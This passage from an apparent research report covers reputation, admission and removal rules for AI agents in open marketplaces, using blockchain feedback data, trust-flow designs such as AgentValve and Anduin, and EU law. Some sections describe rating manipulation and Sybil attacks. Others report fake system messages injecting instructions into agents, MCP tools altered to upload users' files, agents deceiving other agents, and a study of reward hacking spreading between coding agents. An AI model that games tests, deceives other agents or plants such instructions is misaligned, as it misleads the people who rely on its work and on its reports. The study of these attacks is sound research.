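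By 3 August, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, so the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how much the ratings are used.

### What goes wrong with an average

The registry's built-in function averages the feedback from whichever reviewers the caller selects, so there is no official score. The standard's designers warned against including everyone and expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet, so they examined what a buyer would get from a plain average.

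Feedback scores don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers enter a rating out of 100, some a rating out of five, and others a 1 for yes or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even feedback with the same label can mix scales. Under "review" on Ethereum, a 4 might mean four out of five or four out of 100. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* averages only feedback whose labels are on its own list, which makes the average more meaningful but doesn't show whether the reviewers are honest.

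One extreme value can also outweigh any number of honest ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single further rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The agent with the most feedback in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 prevents this but not ballot stuffing. To raise the average of n ratings from m to t, an attacker needs to add n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings. For example, an agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings, and on each of the three blockchains the median agent needed only one perfect rating to pass 90. The costs in the table are the network fee for that one rating.

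Using the median of all ratings instead of the average would force the attacker to submit about as many ratings as everyone else combined, but at Base's prices, matching 1,552 ratings would cost only about $4.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend that each rating point to a real transaction. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Nobody checked the few proofs that reviewers did supply, so they didn't help. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback that claimed a payment, the same share as for feedback with no evidence. Checking the proofs would stop invented payments, but an attacker could still pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the network fee.

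There is little to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of changing a reputation score.

### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

A new wallet usually can't submit feedback until someone sends it currency to pay the network fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back through its first funders and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to a common source. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded wallets on more than one chain.

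A common source of funds doesn't prove fraud. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, so the exchange's withdrawal wallet can be the first funder of thousands of strangers. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but don't mention excluding exchanges. One company might also use several wallets to monitor agents and post the results, a use considered in the later draft on Ethereum's site. The 59.2% figure for BNB Smart Chain needs particular care because it represents only 45 of 76 reviewers.

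The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the case for coordination, but not always for fraud. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of the chain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases, which would be an odd way to promote an agent. Among agents on that chain with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, removing it lowered the score by 11 points, so the flagged feedback there looks more like promotion.

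The test also misses some attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The main test left these wallets out because a contract had funded them, and Xiong and colleagues found the operator only by examining the funding transactions separately. An attacker who knows about the test can also fund each wallet through a different exchange account.

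These errors matter because Xiong and colleagues propose grouping reviewers by shared funding and limiting each group's influence on a score. This would make fake reviews more expensive. But if the registry treated an exchange as a single funder, thousands of its honest customers might have to share one reviewer's influence.

### Starting from members you already trust

A buyer can avoid judging every reviewer by measuring trust outward from members it already trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust on this principle in 2003 for file-sharing networks. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) groups EigenTrust with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, because both pass scores along links until the scores settle. A member scores highly if members with high scores trust it. EigenTrust needs a few seeds, which are members that the network's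 designers trust from the start.

A member's score is the share of time an imaginary visitor spends at that member. The visitor starts at a seed and keeps moving to someone the current member trusts, but jumps back to a seed on one step in five. Fake members trusted only by each other are never visited. Suppose honest members have trusted some of the fakes by mistake, and the visitor crosses into the fake group on 1% of all steps. Each visit lasts at most five steps on average, so the whole group gets at most 5% of the total score. The attacker can divide that 5% among any number of accounts, but can increase it only by winning more trust from honest members.

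SybilGuard and SybilLimit, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006 and 2008, accept or reject identities based on links between people. Both depend on honest members having many links to each other and on attackers persuading few of them to link to a fake identity. Random walks from two honest members then usually meet, while a walk from a fake identity tends to stay among other fakes. A member accepts a newcomer if their walks meet in the way the protocol requires. In a network of n members, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n log n fakes for each link between an honest member and the attacker. SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log n.

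The assumption that fake accounts have few links to honest members is plausible for close friendships but less so for agents that accept connections automatically. On Moltbook, Hackerclaw used fake system messages to try to make other agents follow it. If a message like that worked on 1,000 agents, the attacker would have 1,000 links without befriending anyone. The method can also exclude honest people. A group of developers in a country with few members may have only one or two links to the rest of the network, just like a group of fakes.

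### Why two links can limit the loss to $20

Links are more informative if each one records how much money one member is willing to risk on another. A buyer can then calculate the maximum flow, which is the most money that could pass to a stranger along all routes through members the buyer trusts. Cheng and Friedman's result about symmetric scores doesn't apply, because the maximum flow depends on which buyer calculates it.

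*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which honest members have only two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10. If the units are dollars, honest members can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any moment, because every route into it uses one of the two links. This limit stays the same even if the attacker adds 10,000 identities and gives the links between them capacities of $1,000 each, since the new identities all lie behind the same two links.

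The limit holds only if a payment uses up capacity while it is outstanding. If ten buyers each checked the two links and then paid $20 without recording it, the attacker could take $200. Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces, dealt with this by setting capacity aside during a sale and removing it permanently if the buyer reported fraud. Its central operator kept track of the links.

### Reserving and releasing trust in AgentValve

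Zhang and colleagues adapt this method to a market without a central operator. Their proposal, AgentValve, uses a program on a blockchain to record the links and their capacities. A buyer uses its own computer to find a route to a seller, and the program checks that every link on the route has enough capacity left.

Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C $5. E has no link to C, but it trusts B, and B trusts C. The program sends C the $5 and reserves $5 of capacity on both links, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on E's feedback:

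| E's feedback | The $5 reserved on each link | Direct link from E to C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by $5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | Doesn't change |
| Negative | Disappears for good | Doesn't change |

E doesn't get its money back after a bad purchase. But the route that led to C can now support $5 less, which limits how much the next buyer can lose. B also loses some of E's trust for having vouched for C, so B has a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for.

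A malicious buyer could destroy links between honest members by giving false negative feedback. To reach those links, it generally first has to buy something from an honest seller and give positive feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that the capacity the buyer destroys is at most H − 1 times the total it has paid to honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a route. If H is six, a buyer that has paid $1 can destroy at most $5 of capacity. The attack may cost the buyer less than it paid, since it may get useful services for its money or persuade the seller to give a refund.

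A buyer can also tie up capacity without destroying any. It makes a purchase, withholds feedback until the deadline releases the reservation, then repeats this. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

In simulations, adding 10,000 fake identities left the possible loss unchanged, while under two rules based on global scores it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The $20 limit in the example applies only to the loss at any one time. If buyers don't notice until after the deadline that a seller's data is worthless, the capacity comes back and the seller can take another $20. With a weekly deadline, that could add up to $1,040 a year. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice but ties up honest members' capacity for longer.

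The limit also blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. Trust was so sparse that 44% of the test payments would have failed even with no restriction on routes. AgentValve admitted between 13% and 50%, depending on how many routes it allowed and how long they could be. Under the most generous of these settings, it admitted every test payment in an artificial network of 8,192 agents, but each of those agents had six outgoing links, which is more than a newcomer is likely to have.

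A payment over a single link costs roughly $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees on Ethereum. This is reasonable for a $20 purchase but far too much for the one-cent payments typical of x402, unless the program runs on a cheaper blockchain.

### Inferring trust from purchases in Anduin

Those small payments can serve as evidence of trust. Ramji and colleagues did their research at Circle, which issues the stablecoin used for most x402 payments. Their system, Anduin, rates sellers using buyers' past purchases, so nobody has to write a review or post a deposit. Their data covered 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers.

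Suppose you have paid a translation service $4 and are considering a data seller you have never used. Another customer of the translation service has paid $8 to each of them, and a third has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to score the data seller:

- The plain maximum flow is 4, because you have put only $4 of trust into the translation service.
- If your $4 counts separately for each fellow customer, the scores are 4 and 1, for a total of 5.
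- Amplified flow multiplies your $4 by the number of fellow customers who have also paid the data seller. The two of them can then draw on $8 in any proportion, and the score is 8.

An attacker who owns the data seller can invent any number of fellow customers. Their payments to the data seller cost only network fees, because the attacker gets the money back. But each invented customer also has to pay the translation service, and the attacker doesn't recover that money. In all three versions, an attacker who spends m dollars at sellers you already use can't raise its own score above m.

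Ramji and colleagues tested these scores on 813 buyers who, in the 30 days after 21 June 2026, paid a seller they had never used before. For each score, they measured how often it put that seller first on the buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average. They also calculated what an attacker would have to spend to come first on all 813 lists.

| Score | Buyer's next seller came first | Cost of first place on every list |
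|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who have paid the seller | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of fellow customers who have paid it | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

With payments weighted differently, amplified flow ranked the right seller first for 23.6% of buyers. That is hardly better than counting fellow customers, so its main advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting all buyers appears even more secure only because the leading seller has so many, and reaching the top ten under that count costs just $848.

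The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. But an attacker can choose which buyers to target. Taking first place on the largest buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. The attacker also receives what it buys and may be able to use or resell it.

Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer already uses. A patient attacker can break this assumption by selling the buyer something genuine for $4. The attacker's fake customers can then pay the business that made this sale instead of an honest one, so the money stays with the attacker. This gains the attacker at most $4 of score under plain maximum flow, but there is no such limit under amplified flow, because each additional fake customer multiplies the $4.

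A payment also doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. In the data, 51% of buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them. A buyer who received useless data and never returned leaves the same record as one who was satisfied and needed nothing more. Scores based on payments protect sellers from competitors' false complaints, but they also leave cheated customers no way to warn others.

The results also cover an unusual minority of buyers. Of 136,646 in the snapshot, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days.

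### Limiting the damage per malicious user

In the 2016 conference version of his paper, Christiano instead limits how much harm each malicious user can do. In his model, users repeatedly accept or refuse offers to interact with something, such as a seller. Each accepted offer yields a payoff between −1 and 1. If all users are honest, they do almost as well under his protocol as they could by pooling everything they learn. Each additional malicious user does very little damage, even if malicious users already far outnumber honest ones. Users don't have to meet the same seller twice, and sellers may get better or worse over time.

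A ledger can fail once a third of its validators are malicious, because validators must agree on a single record. Christiano's users only have to make good choices for themselves, which may be why his protocol can tolerate many more attackers. Honest newcomers benefit because each user needs only a fixed number of interactions before choosing well, regardless of the community's size. But the total damage can still grow with the number of identities, whereas in the example with two links the loss stays at $20 however many identities there are.

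### Getting the first link

A trust network can't distinguish an honest newcomer without links from a fake. EigenTrust gives both a score of zero. Anduin can't rate a seller for a particular buyer until another customer of that buyer's sellers has paid it, and the test with 813 buyers left out every seller with fewer than two customers. The newcomer's operator could ask an existing business partner to be its first customer. An operator without connections could offer a large discount to one customer that shares many sellers with other buyers, since that sale could put the newcomer on all of those buyers' lists of rated sellers.

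AgentValve lets new sellers buy a first link. Its designers appoint some members as trusted roots, which are much like EigenTrust's seeds. When a new seller pays a non-refundable fee, a root gives it a link with a capacity equal to the fee. If the seller pays $50, buyers who can reach the root can have up to $50 at risk with that seller at a time. The root doesn't examine each applicant, but its budget for these links is limited. New buyers with no links can also make a first purchase through a root.

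This is in effect an entry fee, but it depends on how much other members can lose rather than on the number of accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting $50 among 50 identities. If the attacker steals $50 and the buyer reports it, the link is used up and the attacker has only recovered its fee.

For an honest seller, the $50 fee costs less than a bond after 15 months, since the bond in the earlier example costs a newcomer $40 a year for an agent that holds the same $50. Each successful sale also frees the capacity for the next one. But the seller has to pay the whole fee before it earns anything, and at a profit of 10 cents per dollar, it needs $500 of sales to recover the money.

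The fee does little to stop patient attackers, because positive feedback also creates links. A seller that delivers $1,000 of genuine services can gain $1,000 of direct links from its customers. If the services cost $950 to provide, the seller has earned $50 and can then steal $1,000.

False complaints do limited damage. A rival can buy $50 of work from the newcomer through the root, give negative feedback and wipe out the newcomer's only link. But the newcomer keeps the $50 and can use it to buy the capacity again. The newcomer has then worked for nothing, and the rival has to spend another $50 to repeat the attack.

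### Who chooses the seeds

Whoever selects the seeds decides which members are trusted first, and members close to a seed start with an advantage. An established seller acting as a seed could extend generous trust links to its partners and none to its competitors. Selecting seeds is similar to selecting the founding members of a permissioned ledger, except that newcomers may not realise that anyone selected the seeds.

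AgentValve reduces this power by automatically granting links to anyone who pays, until the root's budget runs out. If a root may grant $10,000 of new links a month, a large incumbent could buy all of them for $10,000 and keep newcomers waiting. Zhang and colleagues assume that the roots are honest. A dishonest root could extend links to its accomplices, and new buyers would be particularly exposed because they can purchase through the root without setting a limit on their trust in it.

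Anduin starts from each buyer's own purchases, so it has no seeds in this sense. Because a new buyer has no purchases yet, Ramji and colleagues suggest that the buyer begin with a curated list of sellers. Whoever compiles the list therefore influences the first purchases and, through them, the later recommendations.

Members could choose their own seeds, so a newcomer refused by one seed could try another. Attackers could also set up seeds, but these would harm only the members who chose to trust them. Most operators would probably keep their software's default seeds, which would give its developers much of the power that the choice was meant to spread.

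### Reputations that pass to new tasks and new owners

An agent's record may come from work unlike the job a buyer needs done. Xia and Wang studied 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in everyday apps, and found that the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or for Spotify. A separate score for each skill would help, but few agents have a long record in every skill. Results from related skills could fill the gaps, but they may be misleading.

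If a reputation system uses an agent's record in one skill to judge it in another, an attacker can exploit this by doing well at an easy skill. In Xia and Wang's simulated attack, an agent had a perfect record in one skill and none in another, and such a system sent it the work in both. The average gap between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't have to lie, because its good results in the easy skill can be real. The most effective defence was to ignore related skills until there was some direct evidence of an agent's ability in the skill needed, though attackers could get around this with extra effort. The defence also makes honest agents start without a reputation whenever they take up a new kind of work.

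An attacker who hijacks an agent gets its reputation without earning it. Suppose one of the two $10 links in the earlier example comes from an honest agent that other members trust with up to $300. If the attacker hijacks that agent, the attacker's group can receive up to $300 through it and $10 through the remaining link, so the limit rises from $20 to $310. The limit still doesn't depend on the number of fake identities, so stealing one agent's key can be worth far more than creating thousands of them, and the best-connected agents are the most valuable targets.

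An operator can also sell a reputation. ERC-8004 records each agent as a token that its owner can transfer, and attaches feedback to the token's number. The agent's payment address resets after a transfer, but the feedback stays. In the earlier probation example, customers could safely entrust an established agent with $685 because its operator would lose that much by starting again. But an operator about to retire might sell the record for $100 to a buyer who plans a single theft of $685.

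An operator who hopes to sell has a reason to behave well until the end, and banning sales would remove that reason. A registry could instead show the date of each transfer and separate the ratings from before and after it, so that buyers can treat the new owner as a newcomer. This would work for open sales, but an operator can also hand over the secret key privately or sell the company that holds it, and neither would change the public record.

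## Changes, removal and appeal after admission

An approved agent can become riskier if it is sold or if its model, prompt or tools change. An entry check shows only what the agent was like on the day of the check, so the platform owner needs a way to handle later changes and remove agents that have become dangerous. Honest operators also need a way to challenge a removal.

### Voice skills that changed after approval

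Developers of skills, the voice apps for Amazon's Alexa, can run a skill's code on their own servers, where Amazon can't see it. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues explain in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* that developers had to repeat Amazon's review after changing the phrases a skill understood, but not after changing the code on the server. The researchers published their own skill to show that a developer could use this gap to collect sensitive information.

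Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, tested how quickly Amazon would notice changes to published skills. They published three harmless skills, then changed them to ask for personal information without a reason. Amazon took seven days to remove all three and about a week to remove another five. Amazon's later tests missed some altered skills, and one stayed up for several months. Because the study tested so few skills, seven days is only a rough estimate of Amazon's usual removal time.

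### Tools that change after installation

MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, have a similar weakness. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a user who approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper. Its provider later alters it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the same name and version number, so the user's software doesn't ask for approval again. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current client software doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

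The software could store a hash of the definition the user approved and ask for approval again if the hash changes. This would catch a rewritten description, but not code changes that leave the definition the same. ClawHub also plans to sign the skills it has reviewed, though it had not yet done so when Koc and colleagues described the plan. A signature would show users that they have the reviewed version, but the skill could still fetch harmful content later.

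Nobody seems to have measured how often providers make such changes. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found signs of harmful tool definitions on 47 of 414 MCP servers, but that count doesn't distinguish original instructions from later changes. Padilla's scans also show how quickly a directory can go out of date. 193 of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July 2026 did not respond three days later, although some may have been offline only briefly.

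### Which changes need a new approval

A platform can require approval for every change. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) recommends this for voice skills, and suggests that platforms run the code on their own machines so they can see when it changes. The paper acknowledges that developers would have to wait for each review and that platforms would need to spend much more on reviewing at first. For agents, the wait would also delay security fixes, and the platform might still miss a change to a model the agent reaches over the internet.

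Amazon required a new review only for certain changes. In *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023), developers describe designing updates to avoid another review, for example by changing only the code on their server. They did this to save time, not to cause harm. Most of the professional Alexa developers also had contacts at Amazon who could speed up certification or give them extra functions, an advantage few newcomers would have.

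A list of changes that need new approval works better if it covers what an agent can do rather than which files its operator edits. Suppose a platform approves an agent to read calendars, and the platform's own software stops it from sending money. The operator can then rewrite the agent's prompt without enabling it to send money. Giving the agent that ability would need a new approval, as would a change of owner or payment address.

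The third option is for the platform to let operators change anything and monitor how their agents behave. Honest operators can then update immediately, but members bear any losses until the platform notices a problem, so this suits only agents with low exposure.

### Removing an agent

Removal takes several steps:

1. The platform detects a problem through its own tests, a complaint or a warning from another platform.
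2. It suspends the agent, which stops new transactions but keeps the account and its records in case the suspicion is wrong.
3. It revokes the agent's credentials, including any permissions the agent has passed on to other agents.
4. It notifies counterparties, meaning members who have open business with the agent or recently relied on its work.
5. It settles open transactions. Customers get refunds for work the agent has not delivered, and the operator gets paid for work that passes a check. The platform holds any disputed money, and any bond, until customers have had time to complain.

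On the open internet, no single party can carry out all five steps. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on how much governance the parties share.

Some misconduct is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary behaviour. In experiments reported in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent often delayed a meeting just by replying promptly with excuses. An honest agent with a busy owner might send the same replies. A platform may also fail to act on a clear complaint. Seymour and colleagues mention an Alexa skill that was still asking for personal data more than two years after researchers reported it.

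The platform should sign its notices so that counterparties can verify them. In another test, Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell a second agent that one of the second agent's appointments had been cancelled. When both agents used GPT-5.4, the second agent changed its plans every time. An attacker could similarly use a fake removal notice to drive customers away from an honest competitor.

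### What an hour of delay costs

A revocation list is a list of withdrawn credentials that the issuer publishes and platforms download regularly. Credentials may be valid for a year, and a withdrawn one keeps working on each platform until that platform gets the new list. A platform that can't reach the list must either risk accepting withdrawn credentials or refuse everyone.

If credentials expire after a few minutes, as in Drake's proposed registry, the issuer can remove an agent by not renewing its credential. Platforms then don't need a list of revoked credentials, but if the issuer goes offline for longer than a credential lasts, every honest agent is locked out.

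Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it to steal $600 an hour from customers of several marketplaces that rely on the same issuer. The issuer learns of the theft after three hours and takes another hour to decide what to do.

| Source of delay | Time | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the theft | 3 hours | $1,800 |
| Deciding to remove the agent | 1 hour | $600 |
| Waiting for a five-minute credential to expire | Up to 5 minutes | Up to $50 |
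| Waiting for marketplaces to download a daily revocation list | Up to 24 hours | Up to $14,400 |

The total stolen is at most $2,450 with short-lived credentials and $16,800 with the daily list. But if the issuer took seven days to notice, as Amazon did with the first three test skills, the attacker would steal $100,800 before the issuer began to decide. Faster revocation therefore helps most when detection is fast. A shared limit of $1,000 on the agent's unsettled orders would stop the theft after 100 minutes, even if no one had noticed it.

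The issuer could also suspend the agent while it decides. If an honest agent would lose $60 of profit during that hour, immediate suspension costs less on average when the chance of an attack is above 60/660, or about 9%. The threshold should be higher if customers tend not to return after a false alarm.

### How cheating spread between agents

Delay does more harm if other agents copy the misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They had instructions not to write code specially to pass a test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Those that wrote such code anyway counted as cheating.

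For one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one scripted agent cheated in every round, 64 scripted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most of the cheating neighbours were unscripted agents that had chosen to cheat, so part of the gap may reflect differences between problems or rounds rather than copying.

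On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the scripted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents may complete a round in minutes, so a platform that reads complaints once a day could respond too late. On a second problem, however, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions.

Removing the scripted cheater immediately would probably not have stopped the spread. It had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated early on, so most of them had not seen its code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Correcting the test might have helped more than expelling any agent.

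A platform may need to remove harmful work as well as the agent that produced it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a cheat from the shared record would stop others from copying it. None of the experiments tested expulsion, so they don't show how much cheating faster removal would prevent.

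When the scripted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Timing mattered in a smaller experiment. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. This suggests that a platform should notify members when it suspends an agent, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The platform should make clear that the problem is only suspected, since the agent may be innocent.

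Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so how far cheating spreads probably depends a lot on which models a platform's members use. Agents may also be less willing to copy theft than to copy cheating on a coding test.

### Returning after expulsion

Whether an operator should be allowed back depends on why the platform removed its agent. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the operator could replace the keys and recover the old record. A careless operator might have to fix the fault and repeat probation. A thief might have to repay the victims before reapplying, if the platform would let them reapply at all.

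A harsh penalty can encourage whitewashing. In the earlier probation example, an operator whose agent was in its third month would lose $685 by starting again under a new name. A six-month ban would cost that operator $2,400 in earnings, so returning secretly would be cheaper than waiting out the ban. Unless the platform can recognise the operator, it can't enforce any penalty much above $685.

When a platform penalizes an agent and knows who operates it, the platform must also decide what to do about the operator's other agents. On Alexa, Seymour and colleagues found that a bad review affected only one of a developer's skills and that users had no effective way to see the others. A dishonest developer could therefore lose one skill and carry on with the rest. But if a company runs agents for 1,000 customers and one customer gives its agent dishonest instructions, suspending all the company's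 agents would punish 999 customers who did nothing wrong. It would also let an attacker get all the agents suspended by hijacking one. A better rule would suspend the agents that share the faulty software or stolen key, and the rest only if the operator was responsible.

### Reasons and complaints under EU law

If a hosting service suspends an account or removes content for being illegal or breaking its terms of service, the EU's Digital Services Act generally requires it to tell the user why. The explanation must include the facts, the rule the service relied on, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and can't let software alone decide them. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in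 annual turnover are generally exempt from the complaint rules, but still have to give reasons.

An agent has no rights under the act, but its operator probably does, because the act protects any person or company that uses the service. Sites such as ClawHub and Moltbook seem to be online platforms, at least for users in the EU, but a payment network or a private ledger may not be. The duty to give reasons applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, so an operator who signed up anonymously may get no explanation. A rejected applicant also has a weaker claim than a member, because these duties mainly concern restrictions on existing users.

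The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 covers businesses that sell to consumers through a platform. The platform must give a business reasons by the time it suspends a listing. If it plans to end all service to the business, it must give reasons at least 30 days before, with exceptions for cases such as repeated violations. It can therefore suspend a dangerous agent's listings immediately and use the 30 days to hear the operator's side. Larger platforms must also have an internal complaints system.

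An operator could use these rights if its agent sells translations to consumers, but not if the agent sells only to other businesses. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads the regulation as requiring the platform to have a contract with the consumer as well as the business. On that reading, an operator might have no protection on a marketplace where consumers' agents buy without opening accounts.

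The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of it redundant, as Göhsl explains. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Until the EU adopts a repeal, operators can still use the regulation. A full repeal would end the right to 30 days' notice, which the Digital Services Act does not provide.

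## Measured effects of stricter and looser entry on newcomers

A complaints process helps operators already on a platform, but not people who read the entry rules and gave up, and platforms keep no list of those people. The best evidence about them comes from online markets for human sellers, where researchers could compare how many newcomers arrived and how they fared before and after a rule change.

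Rules can favour incumbents by four routes:

| Route | How it favours incumbents | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Newcomers pay to comply before their first sale, while incumbents spread the cost over many sales | Kickstarter, Steam, Google Play |
| Accumulated records | Customers prefer sellers with good reviews, so sellers without reviews struggle to get any | oDesk, laboratory procurement |
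| Privileges | Established members get badges, higher limits or better placement | eBay |
| A say over the rules | Members vote on applicants or help write the standards | None of these |

The fourth route may matter a lot on a permissioned ledger, where existing members vote on admission, but none of these studies measures it.

### When platforms stopped screening

Kickstarter, where people raise money from the public for projects, used to have its staff review every campaign before launch. In June 2014 it made this review optional for campaigns that passed an automated check. *Opening the Floodgates* (Wessel, Thies and Benlian, 2017) compared more than 230,000 campaigns from before and after the change, covering four years and $1.9 billion in combined funding. Kickstarter's income from commissions rose sharply because it hosted many more campaigns. But a smaller share of campaigns succeeded,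 the number of backers didn't keep up with the number of campaigns, and creators did less to inform backers about their projects.

A platform's success rate can fall without newcomers being worse off. Suppose 1,000 people propose campaigns, staff refuse 250, and 300 of the other 750 succeed, a rate of 40%. If the platform stops screening and 25 of the 250 also succeed, the rate falls to 32.5% even though no creator is worse off. Kickstarter's change probably hurt some creators, because more campaigns were competing for each backer.

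In an earlier analysis of 67,384 campaigns, Wessel and colleagues found that projects became more diverse but their average quality fell, and that backers turned to other signals of quality. *Openness as Platform Strategy* studied a similar change at a leading crowdfunding platform and found that variety increased but novelty did not.

Geva, Barzilay and colleagues (2024), in *EQUAL OPPORTUNITY FOR ALL?*, found that after Kickstarter loosened its entry rules, funds were distributed less equally and backers concentrated on fewer campaigns. If backers started to rely on creators' reputations because staff no longer screened campaigns, the change made it easier to enter but also made an established track record more valuable.

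The effect of Kickstarter's June 2014 rule change is hard to isolate because, in July, a joke campaign to make a potato salad raised more than $55,000 and attracted a lot of press coverage. Some of what changed after June may therefore be due to publicity. Geva, Barzilay and Oestreicher-Singer, in *A Potato Salad with a Lemon Twist*, used a surge of media attention on Kickstarter to study what happens when large numbers of opportunistic creators join a platform.

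The game store Steam opened in stages. Before 2012, its owner, Valve, chose every game. Valve then let players vote on submissions, and from August 2013 it accepted at least 100 games a month. Tom's Hardware's *Valve’s Steam Direct Publishing Service Is Now Live* reports that Valve replaced the vote in June 2017 with a $100 fee per game, refunded once the game reaches $1,000 in sales. PCGamesInsider.biz's *New releases surge on Steam following Direct launch* reports 84 new games in the first week of July 2017, compared with 28 a year earlier. Madanamootoo (2026), in *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery*, counted 4,169 releases in 2016 and 16,939 in 2024.

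Valve's analysis, reprinted in Games Industry Africa's *How are new releases on Steam performing* (2020), found that more than three times as many new games earned $10,000 in their first two weeks in 2019 as in 2013. Valve estimated that opening the store had more than doubled the number of games that did so each year. It assumed that the trend before mid-2013 would otherwise have continued, and it had an interest in showing that its policy worked. Still, the size of the increase suggests that the old rules had kept out many games that customers wanted.

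The median game released on Steam in 2019 earned 24% more in its first two weeks than the median game of 2018, but the game at the 25th percentile earned 17% less. Steam had already replaced its entry vote with a fee before 2018, so these figures don't measure the effect of that change. Steamworks' *Research notes* explains that Valve didn't compare medians across entry rules because the typical game under one rule was nothing like the typical game under another.

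Valve thought that many earlier submissions to Steam were "game-shaped objects" from people exploiting its trading cards, which are digital collectibles that players can sell. It expected the $100 fee to deter many of these submissions, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam Direct launches with $100 submission fee*. Honest developers also lose the fee if their games fail. PC Gamer's *With over 13,000 new games on Steam this year so far* (2025) reports an estimate that, by October 2025, about 40% of that year's releases had not earned enough to get the fee back.

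For most newcomers, getting noticed is probably a bigger obstacle than paying the $100 fee. Madanamootoo reports that 48.9% of games released in 2025 received fewer than ten reviews. In a sample of players from the mid-2010s, 1% of games accounted for 73.5% of playing time. That sample predates the fee, so the fee did not cause the concentration. An influx of weak entrants doesn't always discourage good ones. When many amateurs entered the market that Boudreau studied, he found no evidence that they crowded out the top developers' work, and the number of highest-quality products grew.

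### Fixed costs and the missing Android apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains that app developers had to ask customers' permission before using their data to target advertising, and had to let them see, correct and erase it. A new developer has to build these functions before earning anything. If they cost $2,000, a company that reuses them in 20 apps pays $100 per app, while a newcomer with one app pays the full $2,000.

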